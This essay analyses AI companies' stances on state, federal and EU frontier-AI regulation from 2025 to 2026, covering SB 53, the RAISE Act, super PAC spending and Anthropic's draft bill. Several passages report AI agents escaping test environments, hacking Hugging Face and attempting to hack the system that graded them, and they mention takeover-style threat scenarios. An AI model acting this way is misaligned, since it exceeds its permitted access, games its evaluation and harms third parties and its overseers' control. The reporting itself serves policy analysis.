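After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California tried again with a much less demanding bill, and New York soon followed. Both states' laws mainly require large developers to publish their existing safety practices. Any frontier developer could have supported such laws without changing much about how it worked, but only Anthropic endorsed California's before it passed. Meanwhile, Meta and OpenAI's president put tens of millions of dollars into funds that opposed state regulation.

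### What the new laws require

The experts Newsom appointed after the veto reported in June 2025 and favored transparency over detailed technical rules. Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 to put their advice into law, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 (O'Melveny, *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation*, 2025). The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called the bill "very light-touch" in its analysis.

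SB 53 covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as SB 1047. The heavier duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates also took in more than $500 million the year before. These large developers must:

- publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow it
- publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model, including how far outside evaluators took part
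- send the state regular, confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, and the law protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. It doesn't set a standard for how safe a model has to be, so a company could comply by publishing a weak framework and following it.

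Lawmakers weakened the bill further to satisfy its opponents. They dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They also limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was at first closer to SB 1047. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered companies that had spent over $100 million on computing power to train advanced models, and barred them from releasing a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing the text with one that was almost word for word SB 53, and legislators won back some of what she had removed, City & State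 (2025) reported. She signed the act on 19 December 2025, with the agreed changes to follow in a separate bill.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | Yes | No | No |
| Outside audits | Every year | None | None |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours |
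| Maximum first fine | 10 percent of the cost of training computation | $1 million | $1 million |

A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company that faces SB 53's full duties. Compliance also cost little. Wiener's office pointed out in a California State Senate press release that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made voluntary safety commitments. SB 53 also dropped SB 1047's liability for harm, the most plausible reason OpenAI and Google fought the earlier bill. If liability worried them, their opposition should have faded in 2025.

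### Who supported SB 53

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, shortly before the final vote. It said the bill would formalize practices that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already followed. It argued that without a law, competition might tempt developers to cut back on safety and disclosure. It also wanted developers to publish more detail about their tests, and regulators to have the power to update the rules.

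Anthropic's public endorsement of SB 53 was easy to make because the company already published a safety framework and long reports on its models. The bill also gave it two things it had requested unsuccessfully in 2024: a 15-day deadline for reporting incidents and whistleblower rules that excluded contractors. Its lukewarm letter about SB 1047 was better evidence of sincerity, because that bill would have burdened it more.

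Meta waited until the legislature had passed SB 53 and only Newsom's decision remained, then called it a step in the right direction with "areas for improvement". Google left the matter to TechNet, a trade group that represents it. The Future of Life Institute reports that TechNet thought the bill too broad and feared that disclosure could expose trade secrets or security weaknesses. The Assembly committee listed TechNet as opposed unless the bill was amended, but warned that some groups might not have had time to respond to the latest changes.

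### OpenAI's letter

Sources disagree about whether OpenAI opposed SB 53. A September 2025 tracker of companies' lobbying lists it as an opponent, while the Future of Life Institute lists "no public stance". Both rely on the same letter, which Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, sent to Newsom on 11 August 2025.

Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, asked California to treat a developer as compliant with its rules if the developer had signed a parallel framework, such as the EU's code of practice, or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. He did not mention SB 53 or use the word "oppose". OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the code, and it had already agreed to let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation test its models. If Newsom had accepted the proposal, OpenAI would have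 met California's requirements without doing anything more.

The Future of Life Institute classified the letter under preemption, as an argument against state rules in general. This is defensible on a strict reading, because OpenAI normally states its position on a bill clearly. The heading of its letter on SB 1047 included the bill's number and the word "OPPOSE" (OpenAI, 2024), and the heading of its letter to Newsom about a bill on children's use of chatbots said "SUPPORT" (OpenAI, 2026).

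But SB 53 was the main California bill that the proposal would have affected. In *The Safe Harbor Trap*, the blogger nomadsvagabonds argued that Lehane was aiming directly at it. I think this is right, mainly because the exemption would have required so little. A testing agreement with a federal agency is voluntary and, in OpenAI's case, covered capabilities relevant to national security. The agreement would not have obliged OpenAI to publish a safety framework, follow it or protect whistleblowers, which is most of what SB 53 does. The European code is much more demanding, but a company could have chosen the agreement instead.

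In an accompanying post, OpenAI (2025) complained of a "patchwork" of state rules and said 1,000 bills were moving through state legislatures. It also wanted the state to spare start-ups, though SB 53 already spared nearly all of them. Its reason was that "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot," which shows that OpenAI didn't consider the cost of compliance a serious problem for itself.

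OpenAI's stance was therefore milder than in 2024, as the liability explanation predicts, but it still amounted to "oppose unless amended", which was Google's formal position on SB 1047.

OpenAI has since changed its position. Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company "has supported" SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that OpenAI supported SB 53 only after Newsom had signed it. Nathan Calvin, who had worked on SB 1047, called OpenAI's account of its record "a little funny".

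In August 2026 OpenAI went further and asked California to strengthen the law. The month before, two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and SB 53 had not required anyone to report it. The 2025 amendments probably contributed to that gap, since the law counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models for this kind of behavior during training and evaluation.

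Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quoted Darren Kimura, who runs an AI company, as saying that such rules could become a "moat" against newcomers. For that to happen, California would first have to lower its $500 million threshold. A better commercial explanation for OpenAI's request is that it had already paid for this monitoring and its large rivals might not have. OpenAI said the new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

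### Anthropic's objections to the RAISE Act

Anthropic doesn't back every safety rule. In June 2025, after the New York legislature passed the RAISE Act, Anthropic co-founder and head of policy Jack Clark criticized it on X. He thought its definitions were too broad and its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents too short. He also objected that the state might penalize a company before giving it a chance to correct a faulty safety plan, and warned that large fines for technical violations were "a real risk to smaller companies". TechCrunch's *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters* reported that Anthropic had not reached an official position on the bill.

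Alex Bores, the assemblyman who co-wrote the bill, replied that it applied only to companies that had spent over $100 million on computing power for training. He was right, and the point about smaller companies was the weakest of Clark's objections. Industry lobbyists were making the same point. The Chamber of Progress, a trade group, called the bill "an eviction notice" for New York's AI start-ups. The Computer and Communications Industry Association asked for a veto, and the Meta-backed AI Alliance (2025) had warned legislators that the bill would undermine New York as a center of AI innovation.

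Clark's other objections match what Anthropic had asked for in California the year before. The company has fairly consistently supported rules that make developers publish safety plans and resisted rules that let a state judge those plans. After Hochul rewrote the act to resemble California's law, Anthropic and OpenAI both expressed support for it, according to IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists. Tech:NYC (2025), a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, had opposed the act but also came to support it, praising its alignment with California.

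### The European code

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, and its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act.

These signatures are weaker evidence than support for a law. Backing a bill makes a new legal duty more likely, but the AI Act already bound the signatories, as it bound xAI, and signing only made compliance easier to prove. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all signed after lobbying to weaken the rules behind the code, so a signature doesn't show whether a company wanted those rules to exist.

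It does show that the company thought it could accept them. In *Europe’s New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary*, a joint statement with Bores, Andrew Gounardes (2025), the New York bill's Senate sponsor, argued that if developers could follow the European code, they could follow the RAISE Act. Ten days earlier, OpenAI had used the same fact to argue that California should excuse it from state rules.

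Meta's refusal to sign the European code was more informative, because Meta gave up the easier way to comply with the AI Act. The refusal was also consistent with Meta's earlier lobbying against the Act.

### The fight over state laws

Companies that wanted to stop state laws could also ask Congress to override them. In May 2025, House Republicans proposed blocking states from regulating AI for ten years. Gounardes and Bores condemned the plan, which would have made the RAISE Act pointless, in another statement, *Federal Proposal to Block State AI Regulation is Deeply Irresponsible* (Gounardes, 2025). Transformer, citing the Financial Times, reported that lobbyists for Google, Microsoft and Meta were pushing for the proposal.

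In 2025, OpenAI, Google and Meta backed federal preemption of state AI safety rules. Google wanted a light federal framework to go with it. The House plan included no federal safety rules, so support for it counts as opposition to the state rules.

Dario Amodei opposed the proposed ban on state AI regulation in the New York Times. LeadingAge Ohio's *Anthropic CEO Says Proposed 10-year Ban on State AI Regulation* (2025) quotes his view that it was "far too blunt an instrument". He wanted Congress to set a federal transparency standard instead. The Future of Life Institute thought Anthropic had shifted by September, when the company endorsed SB 53 but said federal rules would be better than a patchwork. I don't see much of a shift. Amodei already preferred a federal standard in June, and both times Anthropic objected to having no state rules while Congress did nothing.

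The Senate removed the moratorium from a budget bill on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. In December, President Trump returned to the idea with an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge "onerous" state AI laws in court. States with such laws also risked losing some federal broadband money. The law firm Alston & Bird thought the task force would probably challenge both SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, according to *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (Levi, Cruz Melendez and colleagues, 2026).

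| Firm | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code | Overriding state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sought an exemption, backed it once signed | Backed the signed version | Signed | For |
| Google | Trade group opposed it | Trade groups opposed it | Signed | For |
| Anthropic | Endorsed it before passage | Criticized the first version, backed the signed one | Signed | Against |
| Meta | Mild praise after passage | Trade groups opposed it | Refused | For |

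### The political funds

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (political funds that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections), launched in August 2025. It supports light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna each gave it $12.5 million that September. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm had also opposed SB 1047, each gave $25 million in two installments.

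Estimates of the network's size vary a lot. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported in April that the network said it had raised more than $140 million. Its main fund had declared $50.3 million by the end of 2025, according to NOTUS, a Washington news site. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of Molly White's tracker of election filings, gives $80.8 million for the whole election cycle. This seems slightly too high, because the outside donations White lists come to about $76 million and the difference matches a $5 million transfer between two of the network's own funds. The network's $140 million figure may include pledges, or gifts to an affiliated nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors.

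Meta set up its own funds. It gave $45 million to the American Technology Excellence Project, which it launched in September 2025 to support friendly candidates for state office, and $20 million to a fund for California. Quartz quoted Meta's Brian Rice as saying that "a growing patchwork of inconsistent regulations" threatened American innovation.

Anthropic funded Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards and appeared a few months after Leading the Future. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that Anthropic had given $20 million to the network's nonprofit arm and that Amodei had given $1 million to its super PAC. Employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI contributed more than $2 million, so some OpenAI and Google staff were funding opposition to their employers' position. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, noted that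 Anthropic had barred its money from going to elections. But the nonprofit passed nearly $10 million to a super PAC that supported Bores. Either that money came from other donors, or the condition covered only some of Anthropic's gifts.

Bores was running for Congress in New York City, and his race became the main battle between the two networks. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Sledge gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million, or 42 percent of the two networks' primary spending. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June 2026 to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so it's hard to read the result as a vote against regulation.

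The donors then began to retreat. Meta took back $25 million of its $65 million in July and August, according to a New York Times report cited in *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026). The Brockmans had promised Leading the Future $50 million, according to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026), but Brockman told staff that he did not plan to pay the second half because it had become "so much of a distraction" (also covered by Stan). Leading the Future finished the campaign with just over $20 million unspent. Neither retreat followed an obvious change in Meta's or OpenAI's rank, but both followed a public backlash against AI and its data centers, which supports Amba Kak's view that companies adjust their politics to public opinion.

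### The exceptions of 2025

OpenAI led in AI revenue and number of users in the second half of 2025. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close enough in capability that different tests ranked different companies first. Meta had fallen behind after its Llama 4 models disappointed developers that April, though it still had far more total revenue than OpenAI or Anthropic.

OpenAI and Google are clear exceptions to the leader-laggard pattern because both are leaders that supported overriding state laws that would have bound their rivals as well as themselves. Google put more effort into its position, since its lobbyists were working on it. OpenAI's letter to Newsom was formal but evasive.

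Brockman spent a large sum, $25 million, on preventing rules, but the money was his and his wife's rather than OpenAI's. He doesn't control OpenAI the way Musk controls xAI, and Sam Altman said in October 2026 that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Still, Brockman was president of the leading company and was funding the policy it was asking for.

Meta spent its own corporate money, so the evidence about its stance is stronger. That stance fits the pattern on capability, where Meta was behind, but not on total revenue. Anthropic's support for SB 53, like its letter on SB 1047, also fits on capability but not on revenue. Clark's criticism of the RAISE Act fits on revenue but not on capability, though it is weak evidence because it was a series of posts with no official position behind them.

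The political spending was too large to have been aimed only at transparency laws as weak as SB 53. The Brockmans' donation was 25 times the maximum fine under that law, and Meta's was 65 times. Leading the Future also fought limits on data centers, and Meta said it was worried about the growing number of state bills, many of which had nothing to do with catastrophic risk. The donors may also have feared that states already collecting safety reports would later set standards.

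The list of donors is also hard to reconcile with the leader-laggard pattern. Andreessen and Horowitz invest in start-ups, which are supposed to suffer when a leading company uses regulation to shut out competitors. OpenAI's president would have had little reason to put $25 million into the same fund if he had expected state safety rules to protect the company's lead.

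## 2026: the call to slow down and the federal bills

Anthropic shared the lead with OpenAI and Google in 2025, and by September 2026 it was ahead. Karpf wrote that month that Anthropic was "beating OpenAI at its own game". Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus pointed to a valuation above $2 trillion, while OpenAI was seeking investors at about $1.4 trillion. OpenAI and Google were close behind on capability. Meta and xAI trailed, although Meta still had its huge advertising business and xAI now belonged to SpaceX, Musk's rocket company.

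The leader-laggard pattern predicts that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would ask for binding rules in this situation and that Meta and xAI would resist them. In September only Musk, of xAI, departed from this prediction. In October a leaked draft bill showed that Anthropic had offered Congress weaker rules than two members had already introduced, so it too fit the pattern poorly.

### What Amodei proposed in September

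On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies had to improve their models more slowly. One reason was that progress had sped up sharply since about that summer because companies were using AI to build the next generation of AI, known as recursive self-improvement. The other was OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

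His plan had three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because competition law stands in the way.
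3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China, as far as anyone can verify that the other side complies.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, and Amodei asked governments to require the same of other developers. He compared the arrangement to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. The arrangement is a burden, probably heaviest for the leader, whose training methods rivals would most like to learn about.

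Amodei stressed that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wanted time for research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. He thought the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. By 2026 the models were good enough to study, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

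Amodei also wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers this time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Critics could cite this as clear evidence of why a leader might like the idea. But he also had to persuade his competitors, and one would expect him to promise them that nobody would lose ground.

### The replies

Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis backed the call. Hassabis had already said in January that he would support a pause if every competitor joined it. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, rejected an industry-wide slowdown.

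| Firm | Capability in September 2026 | Reply | Fit with the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | First | Made the proposal | Fits |
| OpenAI | Close behind | For | Fits |
| Google | Close behind | For | Fits |
| Meta | Behind | Against | Fits |
| xAI | Behind | For | Exception |

Most of these stances were only remarks. Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to admit evaluators, but the support from Google and Musk required nothing of Google or Musk's company.

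OpenAI also had its own reason to want everybody to slow down. It had told California in August that its new safeguards were causing great cost and delay to its research. A company that has to slow down anyway gains if its rivals must do the same, whatever its rank. But this isn't a general explanation. Mascellino (2026) noted in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Meta had also disclosed a test in which a model reached beyond its test environment, and Zuckerberg still said no.

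Slower development could reduce Nvidia's chip sales, and the company would also lose customers in China under Amodei's plan. He wants the United States to keep its export controls on China while it negotiates, and in November he backed three bills meant to restrict China's access to chip technology. This part of his program comes closest to raising rivals' costs, because Chinese developers would find it harder to get good chips and American companies would not.

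### Would a slowdown help Musk catch up?

The effect of a limit on the speed of AI progress depends on what would have happened without it. A ceiling, by contrast, lets laggards catch up, and a halt keeps the gaps between firms as they are.

For example, suppose, with invented numbers, that xAI is six months behind Anthropic, counted in months of ordinary progress. Anthropic's models speed up its research enough for it to make two months of progress every month, while xAI's weaker models let it make one and a half. With no limit, the gap grows to twelve months after a year. If a law limits both companies to one month of progress per month, the gap stays at six. If the law limits only the company with the strongest models, xAI catches up in a year. Either limit leaves xAI better off than no limit.

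So Musk's support breaks the pattern, though it is consistent with xAI's commercial interest, much like his signature on the pause letter in 2023. But if xAI could make up for its weaker models with its large supply of chips, the gap might shrink without any law, and a limit on everyone would only preserve xAI's disadvantage. Musk is rarely pessimistic about his own companies and may well have believed this, in which case his support was more generous than it looks. Either way, his support was only a remark, and xAI was still suing over state AI laws when he made it.

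Zuckerberg's answer is harder to explain. Meta was also behind and would also have gained from a limit that stopped the leaders from pulling away. But Meta has fought most of the rules governments have proposed since 2023, regardless of how they would have affected its position, so a general dislike of regulation explains its answer better than a calculation about how far behind it was.

If Amodei is right that AI now speeds up AI research, Anthropic stood to extend its lead, and a speed limit would prevent that even if Anthropic kept the lead it had. That counts in favor of his sincerity. However, all the leading companies would save money by racing less hard, which is why critics distrusted the industry's request for an antitrust exemption.

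### The White House accord

Trump invited the companies to the White House on 29 September, and six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his new name for AI. The signatories were:

- Sundar Pichai for Google
- Dario Amodei for Anthropic
- Mark Zuckerberg for Meta
- Greg Brockman for OpenAI
- Elon Musk for xAI
- Jensen Huang for Nvidia

Altman was giving a keynote at an OpenAI event that day. Brockman, who signed in his place, had put $25 million into the campaign against state AI laws.

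Companies that train and deploy frontier models should, under the accord, set up four layers of control. Mascellino lists them:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. It also makes sure that models don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
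3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the reports.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, but the accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The text leaves open the possibility that Congress might one day turn the measures into law.

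Zuckerberg and Huang had both rejected a slowdown that month, so their signatures show how little the accord required. It puts no limit on the speed of development, and a company that broke its promise would face no penalty. The accord therefore isn't a binding rule, and signing it neither fits nor breaks the leader-laggard pattern. It may even have appealed most to companies that wanted no law. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, as though that settled the matter, while Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start" (both in Basu).

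### The FRONTIER Act

Serious work on a federal law had begun months earlier. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had long wanted a law that would override state AI rules. He spent months looking for a Democrat to support one and eventually won over Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. LawAI, a legal research institute, reports that she was influenced partly by the announcement of Mythos, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking abilities.

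A discussion draft of the Great American AI Act came out in June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would override state laws for three years, and that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

The heaviest duties would fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, they would have to publish a safety framework, issue a safety report before releasing a new frontier model, and report accidents to the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Outside auditors licensed by the center would inspect the developers.

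Much of this came from California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found some differences. The federal draft exempted developers with less than $50 million in revenue, while the state laws put some duties on anyone who trains a large enough model. It also defined catastrophic risk more broadly, because the harm didn't have to come from a single incident. If criminals used one model for ten cyberattacks that each did $200 million of damage, the $2 billion total could count under the federal draft but not under the state laws, which require $1 billion in damage from one incident.

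On 23 July, seven weeks after the draft came out, Obernolte and Trahan introduced its part about frontier models as a separate bill, with four cosponsors from both parties. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* calls that pace fast for Congress on any subject. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* gives the main requirements of the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act as independent audits and transparency reports.

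It therefore mostly imposes compliance costs and disclosure duties, and like SB 1047 it exempts the small competitors that a leader might hope to drive out.

Both leading start-ups had published their own plans in June. OpenAI wanted federal law to override state law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's framework, concluded that the company had worked out this preemption in much more detail than anything else. OpenAI left open how to measure risk, where to set the thresholds and who would assess it, so policymakers would have to build most of the system themselves. If Congress had acted on only the finished parts, the states would have lost their rules before any federal system existed to replace them.

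Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework eight days after OpenAI's. It proposed testing modeled on that of the Federal Aviation Administration, which must certify a new type of airliner before it can carry passengers. In an accompanying essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared politicians to Tolkien's Treebeard, a tree that takes a full day to say hello, and described AI as moving at lightning speed.

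### Anthropic's leaked draft

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had shared with members of Congress. A company spokesperson confirmed the draft and called its contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). According to Gold's *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (2026), Anthropic, which was known for its emphasis on safety, was on the defensive within days, and the company's harshest critics were people who wanted AI regulation.

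*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison of Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act. Both bills would make developers hire outside evaluators. The FRONTIER Act would require evaluators to have a license and meet standards, while Anthropic's draft would have them register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves. Under Anthropic's draft, the developer could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

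Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected this to make auditors compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. If one evaluator wants $5 million and three months inside the company, and another will do the job for $1 million in two weeks, a developer in a hurry will hire the second. A rule against paying for good results doesn't help, because an evaluator can attract clients with a reputation for leniency and never has to promise a good result. Licensing makes leniency riskier, because the evaluator could lose the right to work.

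The draft would also let the Commerce Department try to block a model, but only if the department could show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. An evaluator that found such a risk would have 72 hours after finishing its assessment to report it.

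The department could not act on that report alone. It would have to make its own detailed case in federal court, and the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. American judges often give some weight to an agency's expert judgment, but here a judge with no background in AI would have to assess the evidence independently, perhaps within days.

The court would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, now at the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. He said the bill had made him "viscerally angry". The omission is perhaps less serious than he suggests, because the department would have to prove a risk of disaster before the court weighed these harms. But a judge who was unsure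 about that risk would have a list of reasons to leave the model alone and no matching list of reasons to block it.

Both bills would override California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, but leave state child-safety laws in place. Anthropic's draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would probably make it harder to get a court order against a frontier model than it is under existing law.

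The draft would not have let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model at any point. With the state laws gone, only a new act of Congress could have tightened the rules. This was a strange proposal from Amodei's company, four months after he complained about how slowly politics moves.

Anthropic's draft was better than the FRONTIER Act in some respects, though Hashim judged it much weaker overall. He credited it with good provisions on companies' security and with ways of dealing with models that escape containment and AI that does AI research, the two dangers Amodei had written about in September.

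### The company's defense

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics on X. Mowshowitz (2026) reproduced his answer and replied to it point by point in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that congressional offices had asked what the June framework would look like as a bill, and that the draft translated it into one for a small number of those offices. He said the draft didn't contain everything Anthropic wanted, partly because ideas such as pacing were so new that the company was still working out whether it could turn them into law.

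Cimino conceded the most on state laws. He said Anthropic had believed since 2024 that Congress should override them only in exchange for a very strong federal standard, and that any override should be "narrow, even scalpel-like". He called the section's existing language "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it so that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate labs' ability to shut down their models. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reported the promise. Cimino added that some members of Congress were reluctant to vote for any bill that didn't constrain regulation somewhere.

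He defended the court's role by comparing it to how the government handles urgent dangers in workplaces and chemical plants. He argued that the power to stop a model is large, so the law should guard against its abuse without setting the bar so high that nobody ever uses the power.

Mowshowitz thought the comparison worked against Anthropic. Under the workplace safety law, the government can get a temporary order from a judge to address an imminent danger without first notifying the employer, and the two sides argue afterwards about whether it was justified. He wanted the same for AI models, because a workplace accident does limited damage while losing control of an AI system might be permanent.

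Cimino said Anthropic had copied the $1 billion threshold from California law. That is a reasonable defense, but California uses the number to determine which risks a company has to write about, while Anthropic's draft uses it to determine when the government may intervene. The draft would not let the government stop sales of a model that was likely to cause $900 million of damage.

### Why a leader would want weak rules

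Mowshowitz's explanation, which Hashim quotes, is that Anthropic is "more afraid that the government might enforce rules against Anthropic" than worried that the government will be unable to enforce rules against everyone. Anthropic had some reason to be afraid, since it was the company Trump's supporters liked least and the government had already moved against its Fable 5 model in what Mowshowitz calls "a terrible ad hoc fashion". LawAI similarly argued that officials were relying on legal powers not designed for AI, with no due process for the company, and that Congress should fix this quickly.

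Fear of a hostile administration would explain much of the draft, including why Anthropic wanted a court to decide without deferring to the Commerce Department and why it did not want the department to write standards. It might also explain why evaluators would certify themselves, since an administration that licenses evaluators can refuse those it dislikes. But it doesn't explain why states should lose the power to suspend a model, since California had done nothing to Anthropic.

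The need for votes might explain the terms of Anthropic's draft, as Cimino implied. Obernolte's long search for a partner shows that Republican support depended on preemption. However, the FRONTIER Act already had a Republican sponsor and overrode less state law than Anthropic's draft did, so Anthropic was offering more than the sponsors had asked for. Mowshowitz argued that the opening offer in a negotiation tends to anchor the result, so a company that wanted strong rules would not start with weak ones. The remaining explanations are careless drafting, which Cimino roughly admitted to, and ordinary business interest, which Hashim suspected.

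Anthropic's rank probably mattered as well. Under this kind of rule, as under the licences Altman proposed in 2023, the leader would usually be the first to have a model blocked, and its rivals would gain ground while it argued in court. A developer in fourth place could watch how the courts handled the leader's case and prepare for its own. The leader therefore has a reason to want it to be hard for the government to block a model.

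Compared with having no federal law, the draft fits the pattern, since Anthropic was a leader asking for a binding rule. But it asked Congress for less than the FRONTIER Act did, which would make Anthropic an exception. The comparison with the Act seems fairer because the Act had been before Congress for almost three months when the draft leaked. A draft bill that lobbyists give lawmakers privately is also better evidence of what a company will settle for than a public essay.

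### Amodei's November principles

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that differed greatly from the draft. It outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a way to pace the frontier as a whole. Amodei still thought stopping AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable".

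| | Anthropic's draft, October | Amodei's principles, November |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Periodic visits by evaluators who certify themselves | Outside testing and auditing, plus evaluators embedded in the company |
| Stopping a model | Only through a court, for an imminent disaster | Government power to block risky training |
| Speed of development | Left out as too new | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one |
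| State laws | Overridden on frontier safety | States can go further in most areas |
| Liability | State common law kept | Obeying the new law is no defense against a lawsuit |

Amodei's change on state laws was the clearest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that a federal bill should set a minimum and that "states should be free to go further in most areas". This contradicts the October draft, which would have barred states from going further on frontier safety. Mowshowitz, who had been scathing six weeks earlier, strongly agreed with Amodei on state laws and liability.

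The effect of the 60 to 90 day wait on the race would depend on what "much stronger" means. If the wait applied to models much stronger than any other in the world, only the leader would ever have to wait, and the rule would act as a ceiling that rises every few months. If it applied to models much stronger than the same developer's previous one, every developer would wait in turn and the gaps between them would stay roughly the same. Anthropic would do much better under the second version.

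David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. He had made the same accusation against Anthropic in 2025. But the plan seems unlikely to burden Anthropic's rivals, since OpenAI and Google can afford the evaluators and audits, and small developers would probably be exempt. It would also leave Anthropic open to stricter state laws and to lawsuits, which a company trying to write its own rules would normally avoid. Of Anthropic's proposals, the October draft came closest to regulatory capture, because it called for one lenient federal law, let companies choose their evaluators and gave officials no way to tighten the rules.

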